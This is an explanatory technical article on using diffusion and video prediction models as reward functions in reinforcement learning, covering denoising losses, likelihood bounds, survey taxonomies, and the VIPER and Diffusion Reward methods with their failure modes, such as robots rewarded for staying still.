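# Diffusion models as reward functions in reinforcement learning: how they score behaviour and how far the scores can be trusted

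## How a model that generates data can also score behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A rule scores each step the program takes, and training adjusts the program to raise its total score. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images, videos or other data, so it can turn pure noise into new data. Since about 2023, researchers have used diffusion models to supply the scores for reinforcement learning. For example, a network that has learned to generate videos of a robot opening a door can also rate how well a particular attempt fits those videos, and a second program can then train on the ratings.

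Diffusion models are appealing as reward functions because otherwise someone has to write the rule that assigns rewards. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls writing this rule a central bottleneck for robots that learn to handle objects.

### What reinforcement learning needs from a reward

An agent, for instance the controller of a robot arm, is in some state s: the position of the arm and of everything on the table. It takes an action, and the world moves to a next state. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, written π, and the policy is the thing that training changes. After each step k the reward function returns a number r_k. Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

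G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 steps has a return of 0.99^15 ≈ 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of about 0.84, so training favours the quicker route.

The value function V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onward if the agent follows π. Value differs from the reward at a single step. A gripper just above a bowl may earn no reward at that step but still be in a high-value state, because success is close. Many algorithms learn an estimate of the value alongside the policy, which they can use to evaluate a step before the final outcome is known.

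All of this assumes that the reward r_k is already given. The simplest choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm almost never succeeds. If early attempts succeed once in ten thousand, the other 9,999 all receive 0, and training has no basis for preferring one to another. Zhang and colleagues add that a success bit also gives little guidance after a mistake. Making more attempts is expensive on real robots, and *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics among the fields where the number of interactions limits what reinforcement learning can do.

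A dense reward gives some feedback at every step, which avoids long stretches of zero reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual recipe for putting a bowl on a plate, which combines the distance to the target with a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. This takes a few lines of code in a simulator, where the bowl's position is available, but a camera provides only pixels. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls hand-designed dense rewards laborious and sometimes infeasible on real robots. The engineer also has to start again when the objects or the scene change.

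Videos of experts doing the task are much easier to come by, and they need no action labels, such as a log of which motor turned when. They also show the order of events, which a single image cannot. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) argue that rewards that depend only on the current image cannot capture behaviour that unfolds over several frames.

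Researchers could learn rewards from demonstrations before diffusion models arrived. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, but the problem is ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) set out an algorithm for adversarial imitation, which alternates between training a discriminator (a network that separates the expert's steps from the agent's) and training the policy on a reward computed from the discriminator's output. That reward can be −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert.

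### A diffusion model, step by step

Training a diffusion model begins by spoiling data on purpose. Take a clean sample x_0, which might be a video frame or a compressed code for one. Draw random noise e of the same size from a standard normal distribution. Then mix the two:

x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + sqrt(1 − a_t) e

Here t is the noise level, and a_t is the share of the variance that still comes from the data. a_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as t rises to its maximum, T. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) made the method popular with *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. They used T = 1000 levels and a schedule that leaves a_T at about 0.00004, so hardly any of the original data survives. If the data have variance 1, the square roots keep the variance of x_t at 1 at every level.

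The index t counts noise levels, whereas k counts steps in the agent's world, and a_t is not an action. Ho and colleagues write a_t as an alpha with a bar, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses that symbol for the square root of a_t, which can mislead anyone who compares formulas.

The network itself is a noise predictor, e_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. It takes the spoiled sample and the noise level as input and outputs an estimate of the noise in it. The denoising loss is the squared error of that estimate:

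loss = ‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Training lowers the average of this loss over many samples, noise levels and draws of noise. The model generates a new sample by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly predicting the noise, removing part of it and adding a little fresh noise until t reaches 0. The original method needs about a thousand sequential passes through the network. Evaluating the denoising loss once takes a single pass, but a reward that needs finished samples requires the whole chain or a shortened version of it.

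The predictor can also take extra inputs, such as a written instruction or the preceding frames of a video. Given the preceding frames, it models what comes next. Most uses in reinforcement learning depend on this.

A case with one number in place of a frame shows the arithmetic. Let x_0 = 2, a_t = 0.64 and e = 0.5. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so

x_t = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9.

If the network, given 1.9, predicts a noise of 0.4, the loss is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean sample, (1.9 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 2.075, which is close to the true 2.

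This loss can serve as a crude rating of behaviour because it tends to be lower for data that resemble the training data. Take a perfect predictor trained only on the number 2. At this noise level, a 2 contributes 1.6 to the noisy input x_t, so the predictor attributes the rest to noise and its best answer is always (x_t − 1.6) / 0.6. For the sample above it predicts exactly 0.5, and the loss is zero. If x_0 is 5 and the noise is the same, the noisy input is 0.8 × 5 + 0.3 = 4.3, the prediction is 4.5, and the loss is (4.5 − 0.5)² = 16. The loss is high because the predictor treats the difference between the 5 and its training data as noise. In the same way, a predictor trained on expert videos should tend to give a higher loss for a video of a robot that has dropped the bowl. The separation is never this clean in practice, because real data are spread out and real networks generalise in odd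 ways. The loss also varies with the noise drawn, so it has to be averaged over several draws.

### From the loss to a likelihood

The more principled rating would be the likelihood p(x_0), the probability density that the model assigns to a sample. A diffusion model cannot compute it directly, because that would mean adding up every noisy path that could have led to x_0. Ho and colleagues derive a lower bound instead, which in slightly condensed form reads

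log p(x_0) ≥ −Σ_t w_t · E‖e − e_θ(x_t, t)‖² − c

E is the average over draws of noise, and c collects the remaining terms, which come from the two ends of the chain. The weights depend only on the noise schedule: w_t = β_t² / (2σ_t² (1 − β_t)(1 − a_t)). Here β_t is the variance of the noise that step t adds to the data, and σ_t² is the variance of the fresh noise added during generation. A sample that the network denoises well at every noise level has a high lower bound on its log-likelihood. The true log-likelihood may be higher than this bound, by an amount that may differ between videos.

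In practice most people drop the weights. Ho and colleagues tried both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Training on the true bound gave a slightly better likelihood, at most 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better). Training on the unweighted loss gave far better pictures. It reduced the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (again, lower is better). *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) later showed that the common training objectives are the same integral of denoising losses and differ only in how they weight each noise level. The likelihood bound weights every level equally when levels are measured by the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

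Light noise mostly hides fine texture, and heavy noise hides the layout of the scene, so changing the weights changes how much each affects the reward. Ho and colleagues also found that when their models encode an image losslessly, most of the information describes details too small for people to notice. If the same holds for robot video, a plain likelihood may vary more with grain and shading than with the position of the bowl.

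The noise prediction can also be converted into an estimate of what diffusion theory calls the score. This is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, the direction in which a small change to x_t would make it more probable. Kingma and Gao give the score as approximately −e_θ(x_t, t) / sqrt(1 − a_t). In the worked example it is −0.4 / 0.6, or about −0.67. It is negative, so lowering x_t from 1.9 towards 1.6, the centre of the noised copies of the number 2, would make it more probable.

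### The quantities that become rewards

Each of these can take the place of r_k:

- The likelihood of the frame that actually followed, given the frames before it, is the reward in VIPER, the method of Escontrela and colleagues, who computed it with an autoregressive transformer (a network that predicts a video piece by piece, in order) and not with a diffusion model.
- Conditional entropy measures how varied the model's predictions of the next frame are, and Huang and colleagues use its negative, so that predictable situations earn more.
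- The denoising loss can serve with its sign reversed, since behaviour like the training data is easier to denoise.
- The difference between the predictions of two diffusion models, one for expert behaviour and one for ordinary behaviour, gives the slope of a reward function that Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, fit with a separate network.
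- The distance between the agent's own video and a generated video of the task shows how closely the agent keeps to a goal that the model has drawn.
- A trained output head, a small network attached to the diffusion model's internal layers, learns to turn what those layers encode into a rating or a value.

The output head usually needs examples labelled for success, progress or preference. Most of the other quantities come from a generator trained only on unlabelled recordings, which is the main reason people find them attractive but also a reason to distrust them. Zhang and colleagues remark that likelihood, uncertainty and agreement with a generated future primarily evaluate the generator or its predicted endpoint, whereas a policy needs feedback on the motion the robot actually made.

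### Reward source, policy, simulator

Papers with nearly the same title can describe quite different uses of a diffusion model. Xu and colleagues count six roles for these models in reinforcement learning, from planning whole trajectories to improving exploration. Checking whether the model generates actions, simulates the environment, or scores behaviour clears up most of the confusion.

A diffusion model that chooses actions is the policy, or a large part of it. Diffuser, an early example that Nuti and colleagues describe, denoises a whole sequence of future states and actions and then executes the first action. UniPi generates a video of the future, and a second network works out which movements would produce it. A diffusion model used as a simulator takes an action as input and predicts what the camera would show next, so that a policy can practise without a real robot. One used as a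 reward source receives a record of what happened and returns a number, without choosing the action or determining its consequences.

One set of trained parameters can fill more than one of these roles. For example, Nuti and colleagues extract a reward using an expert model that could also control the agent by itself as a planner. The consequences of an error still depend on the role. A flawed policy chooses bad actions, and a flawed simulator trains the agent for conditions that differ from the real environment. With a flawed reward, training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the model scores too highly, which is how reward hacking begins.

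### Probable and wanted

A generator learns what is probable in its data, but the most probable sample can be very unlike typical data. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If it is tossed a thousand times, the most probable single sequence is a thousand heads, which is roughly 10^70 times more probable than any one sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. Yet almost every real run has about 600 heads, because there are so many more such sequences. Similarly, they note that in models of handwritten digits, the image with the highest likelihood is often an empty background. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce these extremes, but reinforcement learning searches for the maximum and may well find them.

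If the training recordings include clumsy attempts, the model will rate clumsy behaviour as probable too. Even if they show only experts, the probability still depends on everything in the picture, and *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that rewards from video may respond to visual distractors instead of the task. Liang and colleagues include a video generator in their survey of robot reward models only if some component of it judges the task, because its predictions alone "describe what is probable or feasible, not whether the task is fulfilled".

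Still, VIPER and Diffusion Reward have both trained working policies, so probability must sometimes be a usable stand-in for success. It remains an open question for which data and which of the quantities above this holds, and how much a policy can be optimised before probable behaviour is no longer close to the desired behaviour.

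## How surveys classify generative models that supply rewards

Five surveys from 2025 and 2026 cover either generative models in decision-making or learned rewards. None gives much space to generative models as rewards, and they differ on what belongs under that heading. The survey by Liang and colleagues is the most useful for deciding when probable behaviour can be treated as successful, because it explicitly distinguishes what is probable from what fulfils a task.

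### Sorting by role, by feedback and by application

The diffusion survey by Xu and colleagues classifies methods by the role the diffusion model plays, and reward modelling is one of six roles. The other five are planning trajectories, representing the policy, imitating demonstrations, exploring and simulating the environment. The survey also classifies methods by whether the agent learns online, from fresh interaction, or offline, from a fixed dataset.

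What Xu and colleagues define as a diffusion reward model, however, is not what VIPER or Diffusion Reward does. Their model generates the reward numbers themselves. Training starts from a dataset of states, actions and rewards, adds noise to the sequence of rewards, and teaches a network to restore it given the trajectory τ (the record of states and actions). To rate a new trajectory, the model draws a sample

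r_0, …, r_K ~ p_θ(r_0, …, r_K | τ, c)

where K is the last step and c can hold a subgoal, a safety constraint or a user's preference. Such a model can represent a reward with several plausible values, which ordinary regression would average. But the dataset must already contain rewards, so someone has to have solved the problem that expert videos were meant to avoid. Xu and colleagues add that the random draws may bring extra variance into policy training.

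Their examples fit the definition poorly. Decision Diffuser, MetaDiffuser and AdaptDiffuser are mainly planners, which use a reward to guide the trajectories they generate. The citation for a fourth, "Safe Reward Diffusion", leads to a paper on decision transformers, which treat control as sequence prediction. The discussion does not mention VIPER or Diffusion Reward. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, which does compute rewards with a frozen diffusion model, is cited only in a sentence about exploration and more expressive policies.

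Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Models in Decision Making*, cover seven families of generative model. Their first version had three roles: controller, modeler and optimizer. A model that scores behaviour had no role of its own. A revision adds the evaluator and treats decision-making as a problem of inference:

p(τ | O = 1) ∝ p(τ) · p(O = 1 | τ)

O = 1 means that the trajectory counts as optimal. The controller and the modeler supply p(τ), the probability of the trajectory under the policy and the dynamics of the world. The evaluator supplies p(O = 1 | τ), which Li and colleagues take to be proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward. The optimizer then searches for trajectories that score well under the two combined. This usefully separates how probable a trajectory is from how desirable it is, but none of the evaluators in the catalogue is a diffusion model.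 They are energy-based models (networks that assign low values to compatible data), adversarial discriminators and statistical safety checks. Generative models that estimate densities appear as safety monitors, which can veto an action or reduce its reward if it is too unfamiliar.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies rewards by their source (people or AI), by what drives the agent (the task itself or an intrinsic motive such as curiosity), and by what the reward is learned from (demonstrations, goals or preferences). Its category of AI-generated rewards covers those from language models and vision-language models. It mentions diffusion models only briefly, under future directions. VIPER would presumably go under demonstrations.

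Density models do appear in the part on curiosity, where an agent receives more reward for reaching states it has seldom visited. Density estimates replace visit counts when there are too many states to count. A surprising frame therefore raises a curiosity bonus but lowers VIPER's reward. The two are compatible because a curiosity model learns from the agent's own experience, whereas VIPER's model learns from the expert's.

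VIPER and Diffusion Reward appear in the survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, as its two examples of video models used only to predict rewards. The survey briefly describes three approaches. A video model can predict the reward along with the next frames, a vision-language model can judge the generated frames, or the reward can be computed directly from likelihood or conditional entropy. Mei and colleagues write that vision-language models generalise better but can hallucinate and mislead the policy, though they give no measurements to support the comparison. Hallucination is also one of their main criticisms of video generators, which produce objects that vanish or deform impossibly. A real robot cannot get a high likelihood score by carrying out an impossible motion, but a model that assigns probability to impossible futures has less to assign to possible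 ones.

### Five questions a reward can answer

Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods by the question that each one's "native output" answers, meaning whatever the model returns before any further processing. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate. It does so, then knocks the bowl off, and the gripper is now hovering nearby. The five families would each report something different about this moment (the answers in the last column are invented):

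| Family | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 40 per cent |
| Relative | Which of two states or attempts is better? | The state before the fall |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | About six seconds to go |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Not done; the bowl fell after a correct placement |

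An output of 0.8 could belong to several of these families. As a probability of success it has a fixed meaning, and so does 80 per cent progress once someone has defined the scale. A utility learned from comparisons has no such meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, which many of these methods use, the probability that attempt A beats attempt B is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

so adding 10 to both utilities changes nothing. Only the difference between them counts.

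Estimates of progress depend on what progress is measured against. Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that pulls back to get a better grip. A measure of distance to the goal image may count this as a setback. A model trained on elapsed time may score it as progress whether or not it helps, and a model that first lists the remaining steps will score it as progress if those steps include regrasping.

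Temporal value is the most varied family because it covers progress within a stage, time remaining and expected return. Expected return depends on the policy as well as the scene. After the bowl falls, expected return might hardly change under a policy that reliably picks it up again, but would drop sharply under one that never recovers. A progress estimate of 80 per cent, however, should drop under either policy.

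The scheme classifies methods by output rather than architecture, so those that use generators appear in several categories. World-VLA-Loop, an outcome model, computes its reward from the internal codes of generated video. World-Env scores imagined video for progress. Dream2Reward is in the relative family because it compares the actual transition with a predicted successful one. The temporal value category includes TeViR, which tracks how far the agent has got along a generated reference video, and ViVa, which repurposes a video generator as a value model.

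### When probable amounts to fulfilled

Liang and colleagues include a video generator only if it has a component that judges the task, and they apply the same rule to policies and world models. Researchers must be able to query that component or remove it on its own, and likelihoods alone do not qualify. ViVa is included because it outputs a value.

Liang and colleagues also exclude VIPER and Diffusion Reward from their corpus, but give a different reason. They group the two with "evaluators without foundation models", and their survey includes only work that uses CLIP (a network that places images and captions in a shared space) or a later foundation model. The rule about fulfilment would probably exclude both anyway, because neither has a separate part that judges the task.

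Is the rule right, though? The factorisation from Li and colleagues gives a way to check. A generator trained only on successful attempts estimates p(τ | O = 1), and taking logarithms gives

log p(τ | O = 1) = log p(O = 1 | τ) + log p(τ) − log p(O = 1)

The first term on the right measures how well an attempt fulfils the task. The middle term measures how common the behaviour is among all attempts, good and bad, and the last term is the same for every attempt. Likelihood under expert data is therefore only guaranteed to rank two attempts by fulfilment if they are about equally common among all attempts.

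This matters most when the model rates short clips. Suppose that of 1,000 clips from all attempts, one shows the arm lowering the bowl onto the plate and 20 show it waiting. Success follows 90 per cent of lowering clips and 9 per cent of waiting clips, so the successful attempts contribute an average of 0.9 lowering clips and 1.8 waiting clips. A model trained on those successes will rate waiting as twice as probable as lowering, although waiting is only a tenth as good a sign of success. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a model of ordinary behaviour would remove the middle term, which is one argument for comparing two models, as Nuti and colleagues do. Conditioning on earlier frames also helps the model distinguish a normal pause from one that has gone on too long.

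There is a case where likelihood alone is enough. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues describe, assumes that experts produce a trajectory with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. It follows that log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z, so ranking attempts by likelihood is the same as ranking them by total reward. If experts really behave this way, "probable under expert data" is a judgement of the task.

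A reward based on log-likelihood treats an expert's habits as preferences. If the expert passes a vase on the left 80 per cent of the time and on the right 20 per cent, the left route scores higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, even if both routes work equally well. Chance also affects the score, because the probability of a trajectory depends on the physics of the world as well as the expert's choices. A trajectory in which a bowl wobbles unusually before it settles has a lower likelihood, even if the expert would have been happy with the result.

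If success is a strict yes-or-no criterion, a perfect model of complete successful attempts would assign every failed attempt probability zero, so likelihood would separate success from failure exactly. A trained network only approximates such a model. Liang and colleagues observe that a learned judgement of success can reject only the kinds of failed endings covered by its negative examples, so rejecting the wrong object or destination requires suitable negatives or a check against the instruction. A model trained only on expert videos has no negatives, and a failure such as a bowl placed just beside the plate may change the image less than an irrelevant difference such as a moved lamp.

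So the rule is right as a warning, even for models that are given whole scenes. Li and colleagues point out that a driving model may produce a highly likely trajectory that crosses a lane boundary. Some methods in Liang and colleagues' own corpus, such as ReWorld, rate generated videos separately for physical realism and task completion, because a realistic video can show a failed task.

It is less convincing as a way to decide which methods count as reward models. The corpus includes RoboCLIP, which rates behaviour by its similarity to a demonstration. Liang and colleagues allow the task specification to be a demonstration, and they allow it to be fixed inside the evaluator. By that standard, VIPER's trained weights could count as a specification learned from many demonstrations. GRAPE, a hybrid, even uses likelihood as one of its three terms for ranking attempts.

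The corpus also includes progress models trained on the order of frames in successful videos. They rely on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion, which holds for the demonstrations but not for an agent that hesitates or drops things. VIPER relies on a similar assumption, that expert-like behaviour is good. Unlike VIPER, a progress model is at least meant to measure something about the task, though only testing can show whether it does.

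### Different lists, and no direct comparison

These surveys list quite different methods as reward models. Xu and colleagues use Decision Diffuser as an example of reward modelling, while Li and colleagues classify it as a controller. Mei and colleagues put World-Env under dynamics prediction because it simulates what follows an action, while Liang and colleagues include it among reward models because it gives the simulated video a progress score. Neither placement is wrong, but readers can infer little from a method's label about what its reward measures.

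The surveys disagree more about vision-language models. Yu and colleagues call them highly effective for specifying rewards in visually complex environments, while Mei and colleagues worry about hallucination. Of the five groups, only Liang and colleagues ran an experiment. The best evaluators on their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, were good at picking out the better complete attempts but poor at tracking setbacks during an attempt, which gives some support to both views.

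Their study covers 27 evaluators, but not VIPER, Diffusion Reward, TeViR or ViVa. So none of the surveys measures how well a video model's likelihood separates success from failure. They also don't test Mei and colleagues' comparison of video models with vision-language models by checking which does this better on the same recordings.

Yu and colleagues describe two ways to measure the quality of a learned reward. One is to train a policy on the reward and see how well the policy performs, though the result also depends on the training algorithm and on chance in the environment. The other is to compute the distance between the learned reward and the true one, which requires knowing the true reward. Liang and colleagues' benchmark avoids both difficulties by using labelled recordings. But because the recordings are fixed, the benchmark cannot test whether a rating that works on existing behaviour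 still works after a policy has been trained for a million steps to raise it.

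## Rewarding predictable behaviour with likelihood and entropy

VIPER and Diffusion Reward both reward behaviour that a video model can easily predict. The main difference is that VIPER rates the frame the agent reached, while Diffusion Reward rates the model's predictions, regardless of which frame follows. Experiments with both methods give some evidence about what happens when an agent spends millions of steps raising the rating.

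### VIPER: the log-probability of the next frame

VIPER (2023), short for Video Prediction Rewards, came first. Escontrela and colleagues first train a network that compresses each 64 × 64 pixel frame into a grid of codes, where each code is one of 1,024 possibilities. A transformer then learns to predict the codes of expert videos one after another. Write f_k for the frame at step k and m for the number of earlier frames the transformer can use. The reward is

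r_k = ln p_θ(f_{k+1} | f_{k−m}, …, f_k)

p_θ is the probability of the codes, used as an approximation of the frame's probability. Computing the exact value would require summing over every possible combination of codes.

The reward for a frame is the sum of the log-probabilities of its codes. The simplest environments have 64 codes per frame. If the model gave every correct code a probability of 99 per cent, the reward would be 64 × ln 0.99, or about −0.6. If it guessed uniformly among the 1,024 possible codes, the reward would be about −444. The transformer computes this reward in a single pass, and Escontrela and colleagues chose it over a diffusion model partly because it computes likelihoods quickly. The reward is frozen, meaning that the video model stays fixed while the policy trains.

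### Why the most likely video is the wrong target

The earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time shows the trouble with maximising this reward. A run of a thousand heads has a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.6 ≈ −511, whereas a typical run of 600 heads and 400 tails has one of 600 × ln 0.6 + 400 × ln 0.4 ≈ −673. An agent that could choose how each toss lands and was rewarded only for likelihood would learn to produce heads every time.

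Escontrela and colleagues therefore start from a different objective, which is to match the whole distribution of expert videos. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Let p be the video model's distribution over complete videos F, and q the distribution of the videos that the agent produces. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(F) − ln p(F)] = −E_q[ln p(F)] − H(q)

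Here E_q is the average over the agent's videos, and H(q) = −E_q[ln q(F)] is their entropy, which measures how varied they are. The probability of a video is the product of the probabilities of its frames, each given the frames before it, so both terms split into sums over steps. Minimising the divergence amounts to maximising

Σ_k ( E_q[ln p(f_{k+1} | f_1, …, f_k)] + H[q(f_{k+1} | f_1, …, f_k)] )

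The first term is VIPER's reward. The second, which Escontrela and colleagues call the exploration term, increases as the agent's behaviour becomes more varied.

In the coin example, an agent that always produces heads has an entropy of zero, so its total is −511. An agent that matches the coin's probabilities exactly gets −673 from the first term and +673 from the second, for a total of 0, the highest possible. Too much variety also lowers the total. An agent that produces heads and tails with equal probability gets −713.6 + 693.1, or about −20.

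The entropy of an agent's videos is hard to compute, so VIPER replaces it with a novelty bonus, and the agent receives r_k plus λ times the bonus. One version of the bonus, Plan2Explore, measures how much several models of the environment disagree about the next step. The other, random network distillation (RND), trains a predictor to reproduce the output of a fixed random network and uses the predictor's error as the bonus, since the error is larger for unfamiliar frames.

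This substitution weakens the argument somewhat, because a novelty bonus shrinks as things become familiar, while entropy does not. Heads and tails would both soon be familiar to a coin-tossing agent, so the bonus would fade however it tossed the coin, and a thousand heads would again be ahead by 162. The derivation therefore gives a reason for adding some exploration term, but it doesn't show that the reward used in practice has its maximum in the right place.

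Experiments have given different results on how much the bonus matters. When Escontrela and colleagues removed it on simulated control tasks, the policy's behaviour collapsed, and performance improved as they raised λ. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, tested a successor to VIPER on three similar tasks. Removing the bonus improved performance on some of them but severely reduced it on others, such as one in which a simulated cheetah has to run.

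### What VIPER achieved on 28 tasks

Fifteen of the tasks are from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies balance, swing or run. Seven are Atari games, and six are robot-arm tasks from RLBench. The VIPER agents saw only pixels and never received the true reward.

Escontrela and colleagues did, however, use the true reward to produce the expert videos for the control tasks and Atari. They trained agents on this reward until performance stopped improving, then kept the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task. For RLBench, a motion planner with access to the simulator's full state produced 100 demonstrations per task. The experiments therefore show that a policy can recover behaviour that someone could already produce in the same environment. Escontrela and colleagues list this need for matching expert videos as a limitation.

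On the control tasks, agents trained with VIPER performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true dense reward and the full state. On Atari, they came close to agents trained on the game's own reward. On RLBench, they did better than agents trained on the true reward, which is very sparse there. A single video model, given a label for the task, provided the reward for every task in a collection.

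VIPER outperformed the main baseline, an adversarial imitation method called Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), on the control tasks and on Atari. AMP did much worse when it was trained on expert videos of all the tasks at once. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have learned to classify every frame of the current task as fake, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

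I think this is a weak comparison of likelihood with adversarial training, because the AMP discriminator used only the current observation while VIPER's model used up to 16 frames. Yang and colleagues add some support for likelihood. They gave two adversarial methods the same modern learning algorithm as their likelihood reward, and both still learned poorly and erratically.

One experiment tested a combination of robot and task that was missing from the training videos. The model trained on videos of one type of arm doing 23 tasks and another doing 30, with 20 tasks common to both. Using the model's reward, a policy then learned a saucepan task that the videos had never shown the second arm doing. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task.

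### Robots that hardly moved, and a scoreboard

A likelihood reward can reward inaction. On RLBench, the video model at first gave high likelihoods to videos in which nothing moved, and the trained policies rarely moved or touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the high frame rate and the arm's slow start in the demonstrations. Adjacent frames were almost identical, so "no change" was usually a good prediction. The team fixed the problem by keeping only every fourth frame, both for training the model and for computing the reward.

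Suppose, for illustration, that the expert's next frame is unchanged 95 per cent of the time, and that the only alternative is the correct movement. Staying still then earns ln 0.95 ≈ −0.05, while moving earns ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. If changes are independent, frames four steps apart are unchanged about 81 per cent of the time, so staying still earns about −0.2 and moving earns about −1.7. Using frames four steps apart therefore halves the penalty for moving but does not remove it.

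Escontrela and colleagues tried a video model that makes a single deterministic prediction, with the reward based on how close that prediction is. Agents trained on this reward also often ended up holding a pose. They point out that a model given no earlier frames would lead to stationary behaviour on many tasks, because the agent could stay in whichever frame scored highest. Giving the model more earlier frames improved performance, with diminishing returns.

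The second failure was in Atari Pong, where the expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every training video. Once a learning agent conceded a point, every later frame contained a digit that had never appeared there in the training videos, and the agent began to play more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard when training the video model made the policies more stable. This fix is slightly awkward because the scoreboard is the only part of the screen that shows the true objective. It also requires a person to know in advance which pixels will cause trouble.

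Compression can cause the opposite problem. If the grid of codes is too small, it may leave out something essential, such as the ball in Breakout, and then no amount of training will make the likelihood depend on it.

### High likelihood for simple images

These failures fit a wider pattern in which generative models often give very high likelihoods to simple images unlike their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. New photographs from the same collection averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. Pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from the training data, averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely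 by about 3,300 bits per image.

They found the same thing with an autoregressive model, the broad type that VIPER uses, and with a variational autoencoder. When Glow was instead trained on house numbers, it did not give photographs a higher likelihood.

Diffusion models have the same problem. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers a diffusion model towards its high-density regions. Depending on the noise level at which the steering began, the sampler produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a collection of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image. Blurring a picture raised its likelihood. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) also found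 that a flow-based model gave very high likelihoods to sketches, although its training set contained hardly any.

A typicality test tries to avoid this problem by treating an input as suspicious if its log-likelihood is too far from the usual value in either direction. A thousand heads would fail because their log-likelihood is 162 too high. But *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) includes cases where this test fails too. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images overlapped so much with those of new faces that the test could not reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

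A plain background should matter less for video rewards than for single images, because VIPER's model receives the preceding frames and can predict most of the table, the lighting and the background from them. However, simple changes between frames may still score too well. The simplest case is no change at all, which did score too well on RLBench.

### Diffusion Reward: the entropy of the prediction

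Huang and colleagues replaced both the video model and the quantity taken from it. They reasoned that a diffusion model should generate very similar next frames when the preceding frames look like expert behaviour, and more varied ones otherwise. They checked this on seven tasks from MetaWorld, a collection of simulated gripper tasks, by measuring the perceptual distance between generated frames. The distance was 0.017 after expert histories, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.060 when all of them were. However, the expert histories came from the training videos, so part of the difference may reflect the model's familiarity with those videos.

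The reward is the negative conditional entropy. If c is the recent history, here the last two frames, then

−H(c) = E[ln p_θ(f | c)]

where the average is over next frames f drawn from the model itself. The calculation at each step goes as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the last two frames into 8 × 8 grids of codes.
2. The diffusion model starts from a grid of random codes and denoises it in 10 steps, given the history, to produce a possible next frame.
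3. The method scores this chain of increasingly clean grids, z^T, …, z^0, by

r_ce = ln [ p_θ(z^0, …, z^T | c) / q(z^1, …, z^T | z^0, c) ]

Here q is the process that adds noise, and the ratio replaces the exact likelihood, as in the lower bound described earlier. With M samples the method averages M such scores, but Huang and colleagues use M = 1. (The expanded formula in their appendix has plus signs before the KL terms, which the standard variational bound subtracts, so anyone reimplementing the method should check this.)

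The size of r_ce varies a lot between tasks, so they standardise it by subtracting its mean over the expert videos and dividing by its standard deviation. The agent's full reward is

r = (1 − α) r̄_ce + α r_RND + r_success

where r̄_ce is the standardised entropy reward, r_RND is the novelty bonus and r_success is the true sparse reward. They set α to 0.95, so the learned term has a weight of only 0.05. The exception is a task in which a robot hand has to turn a pen. There α is 0, because a strong novelty bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen.

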